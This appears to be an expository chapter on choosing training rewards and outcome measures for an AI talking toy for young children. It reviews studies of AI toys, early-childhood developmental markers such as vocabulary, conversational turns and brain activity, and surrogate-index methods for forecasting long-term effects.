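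Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports tests that the organisation's staff ran on Miko 3 and two other toys, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. When a tester ignored a toy called Bondu, it sent several messages to restart the conversation. When a tester asked Miko 3 whether they could talk all night, it answered "Of course" and moved on to favourite animals. Some of the toys offered virtual coins or gems for continued use. Some also limited free use to 30 hours a month, so parents may pay more if their child talks for longer.

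Common Sense Media concludes that the companies deliberately design these toys to create emotional attachment. The tests are good evidence of what the toys do, and the subscriptions give companies a reason to want long sessions, but neither shows that any company used session length as a reward. A song after a goodbye could come from a rule somebody wrote, or from a language model imitating people, who often drag out their goodbyes. It could also be a mistake. In the same tests, Miko 3 mistook the words "sits down next to you" for a song title and ended up playing a nursery rhyme that the tester could not turn off. To find out whether a reward was responsible, an outsider would need the company's training records, or at least versions of the toy from before and after training.

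The Cambridge researchers kept their study of AI toys small so that they could watch young children's play in detail. They filmed the 14 children with Curio's Gabbo toy, then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. The study was part of a year-long project, *AI in the Early Years*, which also included a survey of early-years staff and discussions with them and with 19 leaders of children's charities.

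According to the University of Cambridge, children hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. A reward based on smiles and session length would probably have been high in these moments. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said the affection might just reflect children's vivid imaginations, but she also saw potential for an unhealthy relationship with a toy that seems to love the child back. Smiles and session length would be the same in either case.

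The toy also did badly at some of the things that matter most at this age. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it replied with a reminder to follow the guidelines. It mistook parents' voices for the child's and handled play with several people poorly. A reward for session length would not reliably correct these failures, because changing the subject can keep a conversation going, as it might have done with the child who said she was sad. If the toy had invited the three-year-old to unwrap the present together, the child might have played pretend for ten minutes while hardly speaking to it, and the session could have been counted as over.

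The study had 14 children, no comparison group and no later follow-up, so it can't show whether Gabbo helps or harms development. Many of the parents and staff thought such toys could help with communication skills. The observations show that affection, frustration and misunderstanding can all occur within one session, so a session's length would not reveal which of them occurred.

Older children can keep talking to a toy because they have stopped liking it. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes eight children aged 6 to 11 who played with Curio toys at the University of Washington. They began with friendly questions, but the toys often failed to answer anything complicated, and one child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children then started provoking the toys, calling them ugly and evil and joking about throwing them in the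 ocean. Each insult added a turn to the session, and the jokes may well have made the children smile.

Session length should still play some part in training, because a child who leaves after ten seconds learns nothing from the toy. Lack of use can be a serious problem. In the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, students who made mistakes usually didn't ask the tutor for help at all. A manufacturer could use time as a minimum, much as Park and colleagues used engagement as a brake. It could reject any version of the bear that most children abandon within two minutes, and give no credit for time beyond, say, fifteen. It could also exclude everything after a goodbye from the reward, so that a hook or a sad face at that point earns nothing. These limits would remove some of the worst incentives, but to choose between two versions that both keep children for fifteen minutes, the manufacturer would still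 need some measure of what the children had learned.

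## Intermediate markers and the evidence behind them

The manufacturer could test what children have learned after a few weeks or months with the bear, rather than waiting until they are six. Such a test measures an intermediate marker if there is reason to think that what it measures is a step toward a developmental outcome. Vocabulary is an obvious candidate, because children who know many words at four tend to read well later.

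Three questions decide how useful a marker is:

1. Can someone measure it reliably in one child within weeks?
2. Does it predict later outcomes?
3. When something raises the marker, do the later outcomes improve?

### Why prediction isn't enough

A marker can predict an outcome well without affecting it. Suppose lively conversation at home improves both vocabulary at three and reading at eight, and has a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure) with each. Vocabulary and reading will then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, even if knowing more words does nothing for reading. A bear that taught children 200 words would raise their vocabulary scores, but they would read no better at eight, because conversation at home would not have changed.

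An experiment is the best way to find out whether raising a marker helps, but even a good one can leave the answer unclear, because researchers usually randomise a programme rather than the marker. If a parenting programme leads to more conversation and better language, the language gain might come from something else the programme changed, such as how often parents read aloud. In Baby's First Years, a large American trial, researchers randomised cash payments rather than the changes in family life that cash might bring. The trial's analysis plan, *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026), says that treating those changes as the cause of any effect on children would require strong and often implausible assumptions.

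### Baby's First Years

This trial measured a promising marker in infancy and then tested the children's skills three years later. In 2018 and 2019, researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the US poverty line, shortly after they gave birth. They randomly assigned 400 mothers to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20, a difference of about $3,760 a year. The mothers could spend the money as they liked.

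When the children were one, the researchers recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). EEG separates slow electrical rhythms, such as theta, from the faster alpha, beta and gamma rhythms. Fast activity tends to increase as children grow, and some earlier studies had found that children with more of it went on to do better on tests of language and thinking. The pandemic cut the home visits short, leaving usable recordings from 435 infants.

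Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues (2022) reported in *The impact of a poverty reduction intervention on infant brain activity* that infants in the higher-payment group had more fast brain activity. The differences were 0.17 SD for alpha, 0.26 SD for beta and 0.23 SD for gamma. The beta and gamma differences were statistically significant individually, but none of the three was significant after a correction for testing several rhythms. The estimates also grew when the researchers adjusted for family characteristics, and without that adjustment even the beta difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers still judged that the payments had probably affected the infants' brains, but cautioned that some studies had found no link between infant brain activity and later skills.

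By the time the children were four, mothers in the higher-payment group had received about $16,000. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports follow-up data on 891 children and finds no significant effect on any of the four main outcomes. The confidence intervals in the table come from the paper's standard errors.

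| Outcome at age four | Children | Effect of the higher payment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 700 | −0.03 SD | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Executive function | 783 | +0.06 SD | −0.10 to 0.21 |
| Behaviour problems (higher is worse) | 882 | +0.01 SD | −0.12 to 0.14 |
| Fast brain activity | 637 | +0.10 SD | −0.05 to 0.24 |

Noble and colleagues offer several explanations. The payments may have been too small, especially since inflation cut their value by about 18%. The pandemic disrupted family life, and government relief may have made the extra cash matter less. Benefits might appear only later, or income alone may not affect early development. The four-year-olds were also unused to being tested, and testers struggled to keep their attention.

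In the same trial, mothers who received more cash spent more on books and toys, and their families spent more time reading and telling stories. Many designers would accept reading time as a marker of language development, but the children's vocabulary was no better at age four.

The brain results became less convincing too. Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues (2026) reported the follow-up in *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* and found no group difference in beta or gamma activity. Alpha activity was still slightly higher in the higher-payment group, by about 0.15 SD, but this result was exploratory and only borderline significant. Alpha activity at age one also only weakly predicted the same child's alpha activity at age four, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.22. The team had switched from a portable cap with 20 electrodes to a laboratory system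 with more than 100, which may explain some of the change. They also accept that the first result may have been due to chance.

It isn't even clear whether higher or lower readings are better. At age four, children with more beta and gamma activity had slightly more behaviour problems. *Language exposure during infancy is negatively associated with white matter microstructure* (Estrada, Govindaraj and colleagues, 2023), a brain-scan study, found that infants who heard more language had lower readings in a nerve tract involved in language, so a reward for higher readings would have penalised talking to babies.

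The payments in Baby's First Years may never have raised the marker, so the trial doesn't prove that raising a valid marker failed to improve children's skills. The trial was also too small to detect the gain expected from a marker modestly correlated with skills. Suppose the payments raised fast brain activity by 0.25 SD, and a correlation of 0.3 between that activity and vocabulary was entirely causal. Vocabulary would then rise by 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 SD. The trial was designed to detect effects of about 0.20 SD, and detecting one of 0.075 SD would take more than 5,500 children.

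The correlations were much weaker than 0.3. At age four, fast brain activity correlated at about 0.01 with both vocabulary and executive function, while those two skills correlated at 0.35 with each other. A manufacturer that had chosen between policies by infants' brain activity would have had a respectable published result to support its choice, but three years later it would have seen no sign that the children had benefited.

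Researchers continue to find correlations between brain activity and family finances. HealthDay's *Babies' Brain Development Lags In Cash-Crunched Families, Study Shows* (2026) reports that, in a study of nearly 300 babies, those whose families never felt they had enough money showed signs of slower brain development. The babies were all under about a year old, so the finding doesn't contradict the results at age four. Because it is a correlation, it can't show that more money would have changed anything.

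The trial has since produced another early marker. In September 2026, DUPRI's *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging* reported that the higher payments had slightly changed chemical marks on four-year-olds' DNA, in a direction associated with slower ageing. Nobody knows yet whether these marks at age four predict adult health. The researchers plan to follow the children at six and eight, but Baby's First Years' *Publications, by date of publication* lists no results for six-year-olds' skills.

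### Vocabulary

In a typical vocabulary test, the child hears a word and points to one of four pictures. Most four-year-olds can do this. In Baby's First Years, 700 of the 731 children who attempted the test gave a usable score.

Repeated scores agree closely. The manual of the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, a widely used test of this kind, gives a correlation of about 0.93 between scores taken roughly a month apart. But a change in one child is hard to detect. Test makers set the SD at 15 points, so the typical error in one score is 15 × √(1 − 0.93), or about 4 points, and the typical error in the difference between two scores is about 5.6. A child would have to gain about 11 points relative to other children, or 0.73 SD, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The average effect of the educational programmes in Watts and colleagues' review was 0.30 SD. A manufacturer could therefore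 use the test to compare large groups after a few months, but not to determine whether the bear helped a particular child in a given month.

Vocabulary predicts later language fairly well. The best-known evidence comes from Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who recorded American families at home and estimated that poor children heard 30 million fewer words than professionals' children by age four. *Associations between responsive parental behaviours in infancy and toddlerhood, and language outcomes* describes a follow-up in which vocabulary growth up to age three predicted language at nine to ten. Hart and Risley put the correlation with later vocabulary at 0.58, but only 29 children took part in the follow-up, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. *The education word gap emerges by 18months* notes that the original sample was also small, with 42 families, only six of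 them on welfare, and that researchers recorded each family for just one hour a month.

Teaching words improves reading comprehension, though mostly for texts that use those words. *The Impact of Vocabulary Instruction on Passage-Level Comprehension of School-Age Children* (Elleman, Lindo and colleagues, 2009) combined 37 studies. Vocabulary teaching raised comprehension by 0.50 SD on tests the researchers had written themselves, but by only 0.10 SD on standardized tests. A bear that taught word lists might have similarly narrow effects, although these studies concerned older children.

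### Conversational turns

Researchers often measure talk at home with LENA, a small recorder that a child wears in a shirt pocket for up to 16 hours. Its software counts a conversational turn whenever an adult and the child vocalise within five seconds of each other. The count does not depend on what they say, so an argument counts as much as a story.

The software makes mistakes. *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development* cites agreement with human transcribers of 82% for adult words and 76% for the child's sounds. Turns are harder to count because the software must identify both speakers and get the timing right. Cristia, Bulgarelli and Bergelson (2020), in *Accuracy of the Language Environment Analysis System Segmentation and Metrics*, reviewed comparisons with human listeners and found an average correlation of about 0.79 for adult word counts but only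 0.36 for turns. Recording for several full days would average out some of the errors.

Despite this noise, turns predict later language. Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues recorded 146 infants and toddlers at home and tested them about ten years later (*Language Experience in the Second Year of Life and Language Outcomes in Late Childhood*, 2018). After they controlled for the family's social and economic position, the number of turns at 18 to 24 months explained 14% to 27% of the variation in IQ and language scores, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.37 to 0.52.

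Children also influence how many conversational turns they take. *Automated measurement* reports that autistic preschoolers heard roughly as many adult words at home as other children but took fewer turns. A toddler who already talks well gives adults more to answer, so early turns may predict later language partly because they reflect the child's existing ability.

*Beyond the 30-Million-Word Gap* (2018), by Romeo, Leonard and colleagues, has the same difficulty. The researchers scanned 36 children aged four to six while the children listened to stories. Those who had more conversational turns at home showed more activity in Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, even after the researchers accounted for family background and the number of words adults spoke. But they measured turns and brain activity at about the same age, so either could have influenced the other.

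Trials that raised turns provide better evidence. In *Parent coaching increases conversational turns and advances infant language development*, Ferjan Ramírez, Lytle and Kuhl (2020) randomly assigned 71 families either to a control group or to coaching when their babies were 6, 10 and 14 months old. Coached parents had more turns with their babies, and at 18 months their children said about 100 words, compared with about 60 in the control group. In a later trial with 52 children aged four to six, Romeo and colleagues found that a nine-week family programme increased turns. Children whose turns increased more also improved more in language and executive function, but this finding is correlational because the researchers did not assign how much each family's turns increased.

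It is still unclear whether these gains last. *Language input in late infancy scaffolds emergent literacy skills* links language input in infancy to early literacy in 53 children, 38 of them from families who took part in a programme to increase conversational turns. The study does not establish whether the programme was responsible.

All of this evidence concerns talk with people, and there is no good reason to assume that a turn with the bear is worth the same. Such turns would also be hard to count with LENA. According to *From data to discovery*, the software sorts sounds into adults, children, noise, television and silence, and none of these categories fits a talking toy. A manufacturer could more safely use the recorder to check whether children with a bear have fewer turns with their parents.

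### Executive function and waiting for a treat

Children in Baby's First Years take the executive function test on a tablet, sorting pictures by shape, then by colour, under rules that get harder. Of the 814 who tried it, 783 gave usable scores. The test is practical for comparing groups of four-year-olds. Children who did well on it also tended to do well on vocabulary and visual reasoning.

Training the skill is less promising. Kassai, Futo and colleagues (2019) combined 38 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Experimental Evidence on the Near- and Far-Transfer Effects Among Children's Executive Function Skills*. Training one skill, such as working memory, raised that skill by 0.44 SD on tasks the children had not practised, but raised other executive function skills by only 0.11 SD, which could be due to chance. If improving working memory barely helps a child resist distraction, it probably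 won't help much with schoolwork or friendships.

In the marshmallow test, the most famous measure of self-control, a child can eat one treat now or wait for a better reward. Early studies of children at a Stanford nursery school found that those who waited longer did much better as teenagers. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, repeated the analysis with 918 children from more varied families, and focused on those whose mothers had no college degree. Each extra minute of waiting at age four predicted about 0.1 SD higher achievement at 15. This relationship was half as strong as in the original studies, and it shrank by two thirds after controls for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment. Links with teenagers' behaviour were even weaker.

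Most of the difference in achievement was between children who waited at least 20 seconds and those who didn't. A bear that taught a child to wait six minutes instead of three would therefore be increasing waiting time in the range where it least predicts achievement.

The controls may have removed part of the real effect of self-control, because early self-control could have improved children's cognitive ability. The smaller estimate is probably closer to the truth than the original, but neither comes from an experiment that changed how long children could wait.

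### Caregivers' responsiveness and attachment

Responsiveness means noticing what a child wants or feels and answering promptly and suitably. Trained observers usually rate it from video of a parent and child playing. In the standard test of attachment, the parent leaves a one-year-old for a few minutes, and observers note how the child behaves when the parent returns. Both measures are feasible in a trial but impractical for frequent use in every home.

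Secure attachment modestly predicts later social development. Groh, Fearon and colleagues (2017), in *Attachment in the Early Life Course*, combined many studies and found that securely attached children scored 0.39 SD higher on social competence. They also scored 0.31 SD lower on problems such as aggression and 0.15 SD lower on problems such as anxiety.

The evidence that changing responsiveness matters is unusually good. *Less Is More* (Bakermans-Kranenburg, van IJzendoorn and Juffer, 2003) found that in randomised trials, programmes for parents raised responsiveness by 0.33 SD and attachment security by 0.20 SD. Programmes that raised responsiveness more also tended to raise attachment security more. This pattern, which a single trial can't reveal, is what we would expect if responsiveness were the cause. But attachment at age one is itself an early measure, and *Associations between responsive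 parental behaviours* notes that relatively few studies have followed the effects of early parent–child interaction on language into the school years.

The bear's manufacturer would also be measuring the parents' behaviour rather than the bear's. The bear might make parents more responsive by giving them a rest, or less responsive because the child asks it her questions instead. A fall in responsiveness in a randomised trial would be a strong reason to change the product.

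### Performance with and without help

A marker can also move in the opposite direction to the outcome. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Classes practised maths with textbooks and notes alone, with a chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version of GPT-4 that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer. All the students then took an exam without AI.

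| Practised with | Practice grades compared with textbooks alone | Exam grades compared with textbooks alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 tutor with hints | 127% higher | no clear difference |

Solving more practice problems is normally a sign of learning. Here, many students with the ordinary chatbot seem to have asked it for answers, so their practice grades partly measured GPT-4's ability. They also didn't realise that they had learned less, so a survey of students would not have caught the problem. Students with the tutor chatbot did far better in practice but not measurably better in the exam. A reward for solved exercises would have favoured both chatbots over textbooks, although neither improved exam results.

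The exam covered recently practised material, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting development, and the students were much older than the bear's users. But the remedy of measuring what children can do without the system's help is easy to apply to the bear. With the bear in another room, an observer could watch whether a three-year-old tries a puzzle again after failing, or how quickly she recovers from a disappointment.

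Researchers can change persistence quickly, at least in the laboratory. In *Infants make more attempts to achieve a goal when they see adults persist* (2017), Leonard, Lee and Schulz showed babies of about 15 months an adult who struggled before succeeding at a task. These babies then tried to make a new toy work by pressing a button, and they pressed it more often than babies who had seen the adult succeed easily. The experiment measured persistence only minutes later, so it doesn't show whether such an effect lasts or benefits children.

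Reliable measures of such behaviour are also hard to find. After the tests in Baby's First Years, the testers rated each child's attention, impulse control and mood. The ratings of attention and impulse control were highly consistent with one another (0.965, where 1 is perfect). But one tester made all of a child's ratings after one visit, so this consistency doesn't show that the child would behave the same way a week later. Trying again and recovering from upset without help are sensible things to measure, but the evidence that they predict later development, or that increasing them improves it, is much weaker than for vocabulary.

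### Which markers have the best support

No marker gets a clear yes to all three questions. The table gives the age at which the evidence for each marker is strongest, or at which researchers have mainly studied it.

| Marker | Age | Reliable in one child within weeks? | Predicts later outcomes? | Does raising it help later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver's responsiveness | under 2 | only with trained observers | modestly | yes for attachment, less clear beyond that |
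| Conversational turns with adults | 18–24 months | roughly, over several days | yes | vocabulary at 18 months, later effects unknown |
| Vocabulary on a standard test | 3–6 | only large changes | yes | somewhat, mainly for texts with the taught words |
| Executive function | 4–6 | only roughly | yes | little evidence |
| Waiting for a treat | 4 | unclear | weakly after controls | unknown |
| Retrying or recovering without help | 1–6 | no standard measure | largely unknown | unknown |
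| Fast brain activity | 1–4 | poorly suited to home use | mixed evidence | no good evidence |

For children under two, the markers with the best support are responsiveness and conversational turns with adults. For the bear's users, aged three to six, the strongest choice is a standard vocabulary test given by someone other than the bear. Adding an executive function test would help check that the bear isn't improving vocabulary at the expense of attention. For school-age children, an unaided test of what they have practised is better than any score they earn with the system's help.

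With one of these markers, such as a vocabulary test after three months, the manufacturer could run twelve trials in the three years that one trial of age-six outcomes takes. But each trial would still need thousands of children and give only one result for a whole policy. The manufacturer would also have to work out how much improvement to expect at age six from a gain after three months, perhaps by combining several markers into one forecast.

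## Forecasting later outcomes from early measures

Economists often face the manufacturer's problem. They want to know whether a programme will raise people's earnings over the next ten years, but somebody has to decide next spring whether to keep paying for it. One well-developed solution is the surrogate index, which combines several early measures into a forecast of the late outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) explain how to calculate it, what must be true for it to work, and how well it performed on real data.

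### Calculating the forecast

The method needs two sets of data. The older set comes from children who never used the bear, and it must include both the early measures, such as vocabulary at three and a half, and the late outcome, a language score at six. The newer set comes from a trial that gives the bear to some families at random and takes the same early measures after three months. It doesn't include the language score because none of the children have turned six yet.

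1. In the older data, the analyst fits an equation that predicts the score at six from the early measures.
2. In the trial, the analyst uses that equation to compute a predicted score at six for every child.
3. The analyst compares the average prediction for children with the bear and children without it. The difference is the forecast effect.

Suppose that in the older data, children who were 1 SD ahead on vocabulary scored 0.4 SD higher on language at six (the bear's figures are again invented). If the bear raises vocabulary by 0.3 SD, the forecast effect on language at six is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 SD.

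With several early measures and a linear equation, the forecast is a weighted sum:

forecast effect = (slope₁ × gain₁) + (slope₂ × gain₂) + …

Each gain is the difference between the trial's two groups on one measure. Each slope is how much the late outcome rises with that measure in the older data when the other measures stay the same. If the bear raises vocabulary by 0.30 SD but lowers executive function by 0.20 SD, and the slopes are 0.35 and 0.15, the forecast is 0.35 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.075 SD. Researchers often decide informally which of these mixed results matter most. The slopes instead weight each measure by how well it predicts the outcome.

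Forecasting the outcome also takes fewer children than measuring it. By the formula used for the earlier trials, detecting a gain of 0.3 SD in vocabulary takes about 350 children, while detecting an effect of 0.12 SD at age six takes about 2,200. Much of the variation in children's scores at six comes from things the early measures can't predict, and the forecast leaves that variation out. But if the assumptions behind the forecast are wrong, the manufacturer will get a wrong answer.

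### What has to be true

Random assignment ensures that the bear caused the difference in vocabulary. Using that difference to forecast the bear's effect at age six requires two more assumptions, which Athey and colleagues call surrogacy and comparability.

Surrogacy means that, among children with the same early scores, knowing who had the bear would not improve the analyst's prediction of their language at six. This assumption fails if the bear affects language in a way that the early tests miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise adult earnings partly through social skills that a maths or reading test doesn't measure. The bear might teach a child words but reduce the time she spends talking to her parents, and a vocabulary test after three months could easily detect only the first effect.

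Surrogacy also fails if something unmeasured, such as lively conversation at home, improves both the marker and the outcome. If two children have the same vocabulary score but only one has the bear, she learned some of her words because of it and has probably had less conversation at home. She will therefore probably do worse at six. The forecast is the same for both children, so it is too high for the child with the bear.

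Comparability means that the early measures predict the outcome the same way in the trial as in the older data. Children born ten years apart may go to different kinds of preschool, and a lead in vocabulary might last longer in one decade than in the other.

The forecast of 0.12 SD assumes that the whole slope of 0.4 comes from vocabulary itself. If half of it comes from conversation at home, the true effect at six is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 SD. If the bear taught the children only the words on the test, and they gained nothing else from it, the true effect is zero. The manufacturer would see the same vocabulary scores and compute the same forecast in all three cases.

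A better analysis of the same data could not distinguish them either. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions cannot be tested with these two datasets alone. The older data include no children with the bear, and the trial includes no scores at age six, so neither can show how children with the bear score at that age.

Using more markers makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give an example from online advertising. Suppose a company knows from ordinary advertisements that people who click are more likely to buy. If it then runs a clickbait advertisement, clicks will rise even though hardly anybody wants the product, and a sales forecast based on clicks will be too high. Adding the time people spend on the website would reduce the error, because people who clicked out of curiosity tend to leave. For the same reason, Athey and colleagues recommend using several tests when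 teachers might "teach to the test". The manufacturer could add a recording of the child chatting with a parent while the bear is in another room. This would reveal whether the bear had taught only the test words, but not whether it had harmed something neither measure covers.

When the assumptions fail, the calculation still gives the bear's real effect on a weighted average of the early measures. That may be a sensible summary of a three-month trial, but it no longer estimates any outcome at age six.

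### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. Researchers had randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group and tracked their employment for 36 quarters, or nine years. In Riverside, which had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, GAIN raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

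They then set this aside and kept only the early quarters of the Riverside data. They built the forecasting equation from 13,725 people at three other sites, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The table compares the forecasts with the simpler assumption that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index forecast |
|---|---|---|
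| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the simple approach gave nearly twice the true effect. Riverside pushed people to take any job quickly, so its early effects were large and then shrank. Data from people at the other sites showed how well an early job usually predicts later employment, and the index adjusted for Riverside's early lead on that basis.

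This result is impressive, but favourable conditions explain some of it. The late outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, so with six quarters of data the analysts had already observed a sixth of it. They were also predicting employment from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, which is easier than predicting a child's schooling from a picture vocabulary test.

Because the researchers had the full data, they could also check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, there was no sign that surrogacy failed. Comparability did fail, since employment ended up about 1.1 points lower for people in Riverside than for people at the other sites with the same early records and backgrounds. The forecast was accurate anyway, but it might not be next time. Athey and colleagues also calculated the range of effects consistent with the six quarters of data if either assumption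 was dropped. The range was −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy and −7.6 to +19.4 without comparability. Both ranges include zero, so without both assumptions the early data couldn't show whether GAIN helped.

### Nine more trials, and a British cohort

One success doesn't show how well the method works in general. Bernard, Lee and Wang repeated the exercise in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023), using nine randomised trials in poorer countries, including trials of cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. The late outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. For each trial, they hid these outcomes, forecast the effects from earlier surveys and compared the forecasts with the real results.

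On average, the forecasts underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD, whether the researchers used a single early measure, all of them, or a machine-learning method that chose among them. The researchers suggest that the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped people, and that the prediction equations were biased. The average error is half of the 0.1 SD effect that the manufacturer's trials are meant to detect.

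Bernard and colleagues also looked for signs that an analyst might use to spot a bad forecast. The error seemed to be smaller for simpler programmes, though the evidence was only suggestive. It did not depend on how accurately the equation predicted outcomes in the older data, so a close fit, which is the first thing a developer would look for, is little evidence that the forecast effect is right.

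They suggest treating such forecasts as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That may suit cash grants, which can help a family in many ways that surveys don't measure. It would be risky for the bear, because the forecast would be too high if the toy mainly taught the words on the test.

Picco and Pronzato (2025), in *Long-term impact evaluation of early childhood conditions*, applied the method to the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows children born in the UK around 2000. They predicted the children's long-term outcomes as if only the short-term ones were available, then compared the predictions with what actually happened. This tests whether early measures contain the information needed to predict later outcomes, and it can help researchers choose which measures to collect. But the children's early circumstances were not assigned at random, so even the long-term effects estimated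 from observed outcomes may partly reflect confounding. A forecast could match those estimates and still be wrong about what a new programme would do.

### When larger early gains led to larger later ones

The best evidence in favour of forecasting for young children comes from trials of Building Blocks, a preschool maths curriculum. *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs* (Watts, Botvin and colleagues, 2026) combines four trials in five American cities, covering 3,381 children in 166 schools. The original researchers had sorted similar schools into small groups and assigned some schools in each group to the curriculum. The paper treats each of 41 such groups as a separate small experiment.

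On average, the curriculum raised maths scores by 0.26 SD at the end of preschool and 0.10 SD a year later. Among the 41 experiments, those with larger effects at the end of preschool tended to have larger effects a year later. Each additional 0.10 SD in the first effect went with about 0.04 SD more in the second (a slope of 0.40, with a standard error of 0.13).

The Building Blocks results fit a model in which effects shrink by a fixed proportion much better than one in which they shrink by a fixed amount. Even the few experiments in which the curriculum had lowered maths scores followed this pattern. Suppose a programme's effect falls from 0.50 to 0.25 SD over a year in one city, and the same programme starts at 0.20 SD in another. After a year, the effect in the second city would be 0.10 SD if effects shrink by a fixed proportion, but −0.05 SD if they shrink by a fixed amount.

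The result favours the surrogate index because the slope comes from comparing experiments. Most evidence that an early marker matters comes from comparing children, and those with high scores differ from others in many ways. Here, the larger the early gains the curriculum seems to have caused, the larger the later gains tended to be. The line also passed close to zero, meaning that where the curriculum had not raised maths scores by the end of preschool, it had little effect a year later. We should see this pattern if the curriculum worked through the maths skills that the tests measured, as surrogacy requires.

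The same study shows how a forecast based on correlations can be too high. Children's maths scores at the end of preschool correlated at 0.61 to 0.75 with their scores a year later. Multiplying the 0.26 SD effect at the end of preschool by those correlations gives a forecast of 0.16 to 0.20 SD after a year, but the measured effect was 0.10 SD. Adjusting for the children's earlier scores and family background would probably bring the forecast closer. Watts and colleagues conclude that non-experimental studies linking skills over time probably overestimate the long-term effects a programme can have. Forecasts can therefore be too high or too low, and the manufacturer can't simply add a correction taken from the nine trials in poorer countries.

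The slope may also depend on what happens after the programme. Effects faded faster where the control group learned more maths in kindergarten. If kindergartens improved between the older data and the new trial, comparability would fail and the forecast would be too high, even if the bear taught as well as expected.

The finding covers only one curriculum, one skill and one year. A gain in maths at four predicted a gain in maths at five, which is a much easier forecast than predicting schooling at fifteen from vocabulary at three. The 41 experiments were also small, with about four schools each, and the typical standard error of an effect at the end of preschool was 0.21 SD, nearly as large as the average effect. With so few schools, random assignment can't ensure that the groups are alike, so the researchers relied heavily on adjusting for the children's scores before the programme. Because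 the same children took both later tests, any remaining differences between the groups could have produced part of the slope. When the researchers adjusted more strictly for the data coming from only five cities, the slope was no longer statistically significant, though five cities may be too few for that adjustment to work well.

Still, the slope is close to the 0.46 that Watts, Hart and Bailey found after six to twelve months across many kinds of programme. In Hart and colleagues' data, the slope was only about 0.13 by adulthood. A manufacturer could reasonably expect about 40% of a measured gain to remain after a year, and much less by adulthood.

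Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a public library of surrogate indices, each of which has correctly forecast long-term effects in several past trials. A new programme of the same type could then use an index with a known record. The library would start with no indices for talking toys. To add them, researchers would have to run several trials and follow the children to age six or later. They would have to wait for those results to evaluate the first generation of talking bears, but could use the indices to evaluate later generations sooner.

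### Projecting to age seventeen

Simulation can extend a forecast further into the future. *LifeSim Childhood* (Venkatesh, Skarda and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that projects the effects of childhood circumstances on health, schooling and behaviour up to age 17. The model uses data on 15,380 children from the same Millennium Cohort Study. A user enters a change between birth and age 14, such as higher family income or fewer emotional problems, and the model estimates how later outcomes would differ.

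The slopes come from regressions on the cohort data. The model predicts outcomes at each later age directly from the early change. Chaining predictions from age five to seven, then from seven to eleven, and so on, would carry the errors of each step into the next. The simulation runs the cohort many times, drawing the slopes at random from their plausible range each time, so the results show how uncertain the estimates are.

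Venkatesh and colleagues simulated raising the incomes of the poorest fifth of families to the level of the second poorest fifth throughout early childhood, an increase of about £4,400 a year. The share of all young people who left school with poor exam results fell by 1.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 0.4 to 2.7. The other effects at 17, on distress, obesity, smoking and general health, were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

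The projected savings to public services for a cohort of 700,000 children depend heavily on what the researchers adjusted for.

| Adjustment for other influences | Public savings, ages 3 to 17 |
|---|---|
| None | £242 million |
| Eight influences, such as parents' education and smoking in pregnancy (preferred) | £141 million |
| Five more, such as the mother's mental health and neighbourhood deprivation | −£46 million |

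The right choice between the last two rows depends partly on whether a mother's poor mental health is a result of low income or a cause of it. If it is a result, adjusting for it hides part of income's real effect. If it is a cause, leaving it out overstates the savings. Running the simulation more times can't show which is true, because every run uses slopes from the same regression.

Venkatesh and colleagues compared their results with published studies of family income and found that several matched closely, while some studies of poor families had found much larger effects. They also acknowledge that the data are observational and that the children were born around 2000. Baby's First Years gives another reason for caution, because a smaller sum had no clear effect on children's skills at age four. That result doesn't refute a projection to age 17 in Britain, but the projection rests on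 the kind of correlations that the trial was designed to avoid.

The problem is greater for the bear, because nobody in the cohort grew up with a toy that could hold a conversation. If the manufacturer entered a fall in emotional problems at age five, LifeSim would treat it like any other difference in emotional problems among children born in 2000. The forecast would be the same whether the bear had helped the child to cope or had just kept her quiet while a parent filled in the questionnaire.

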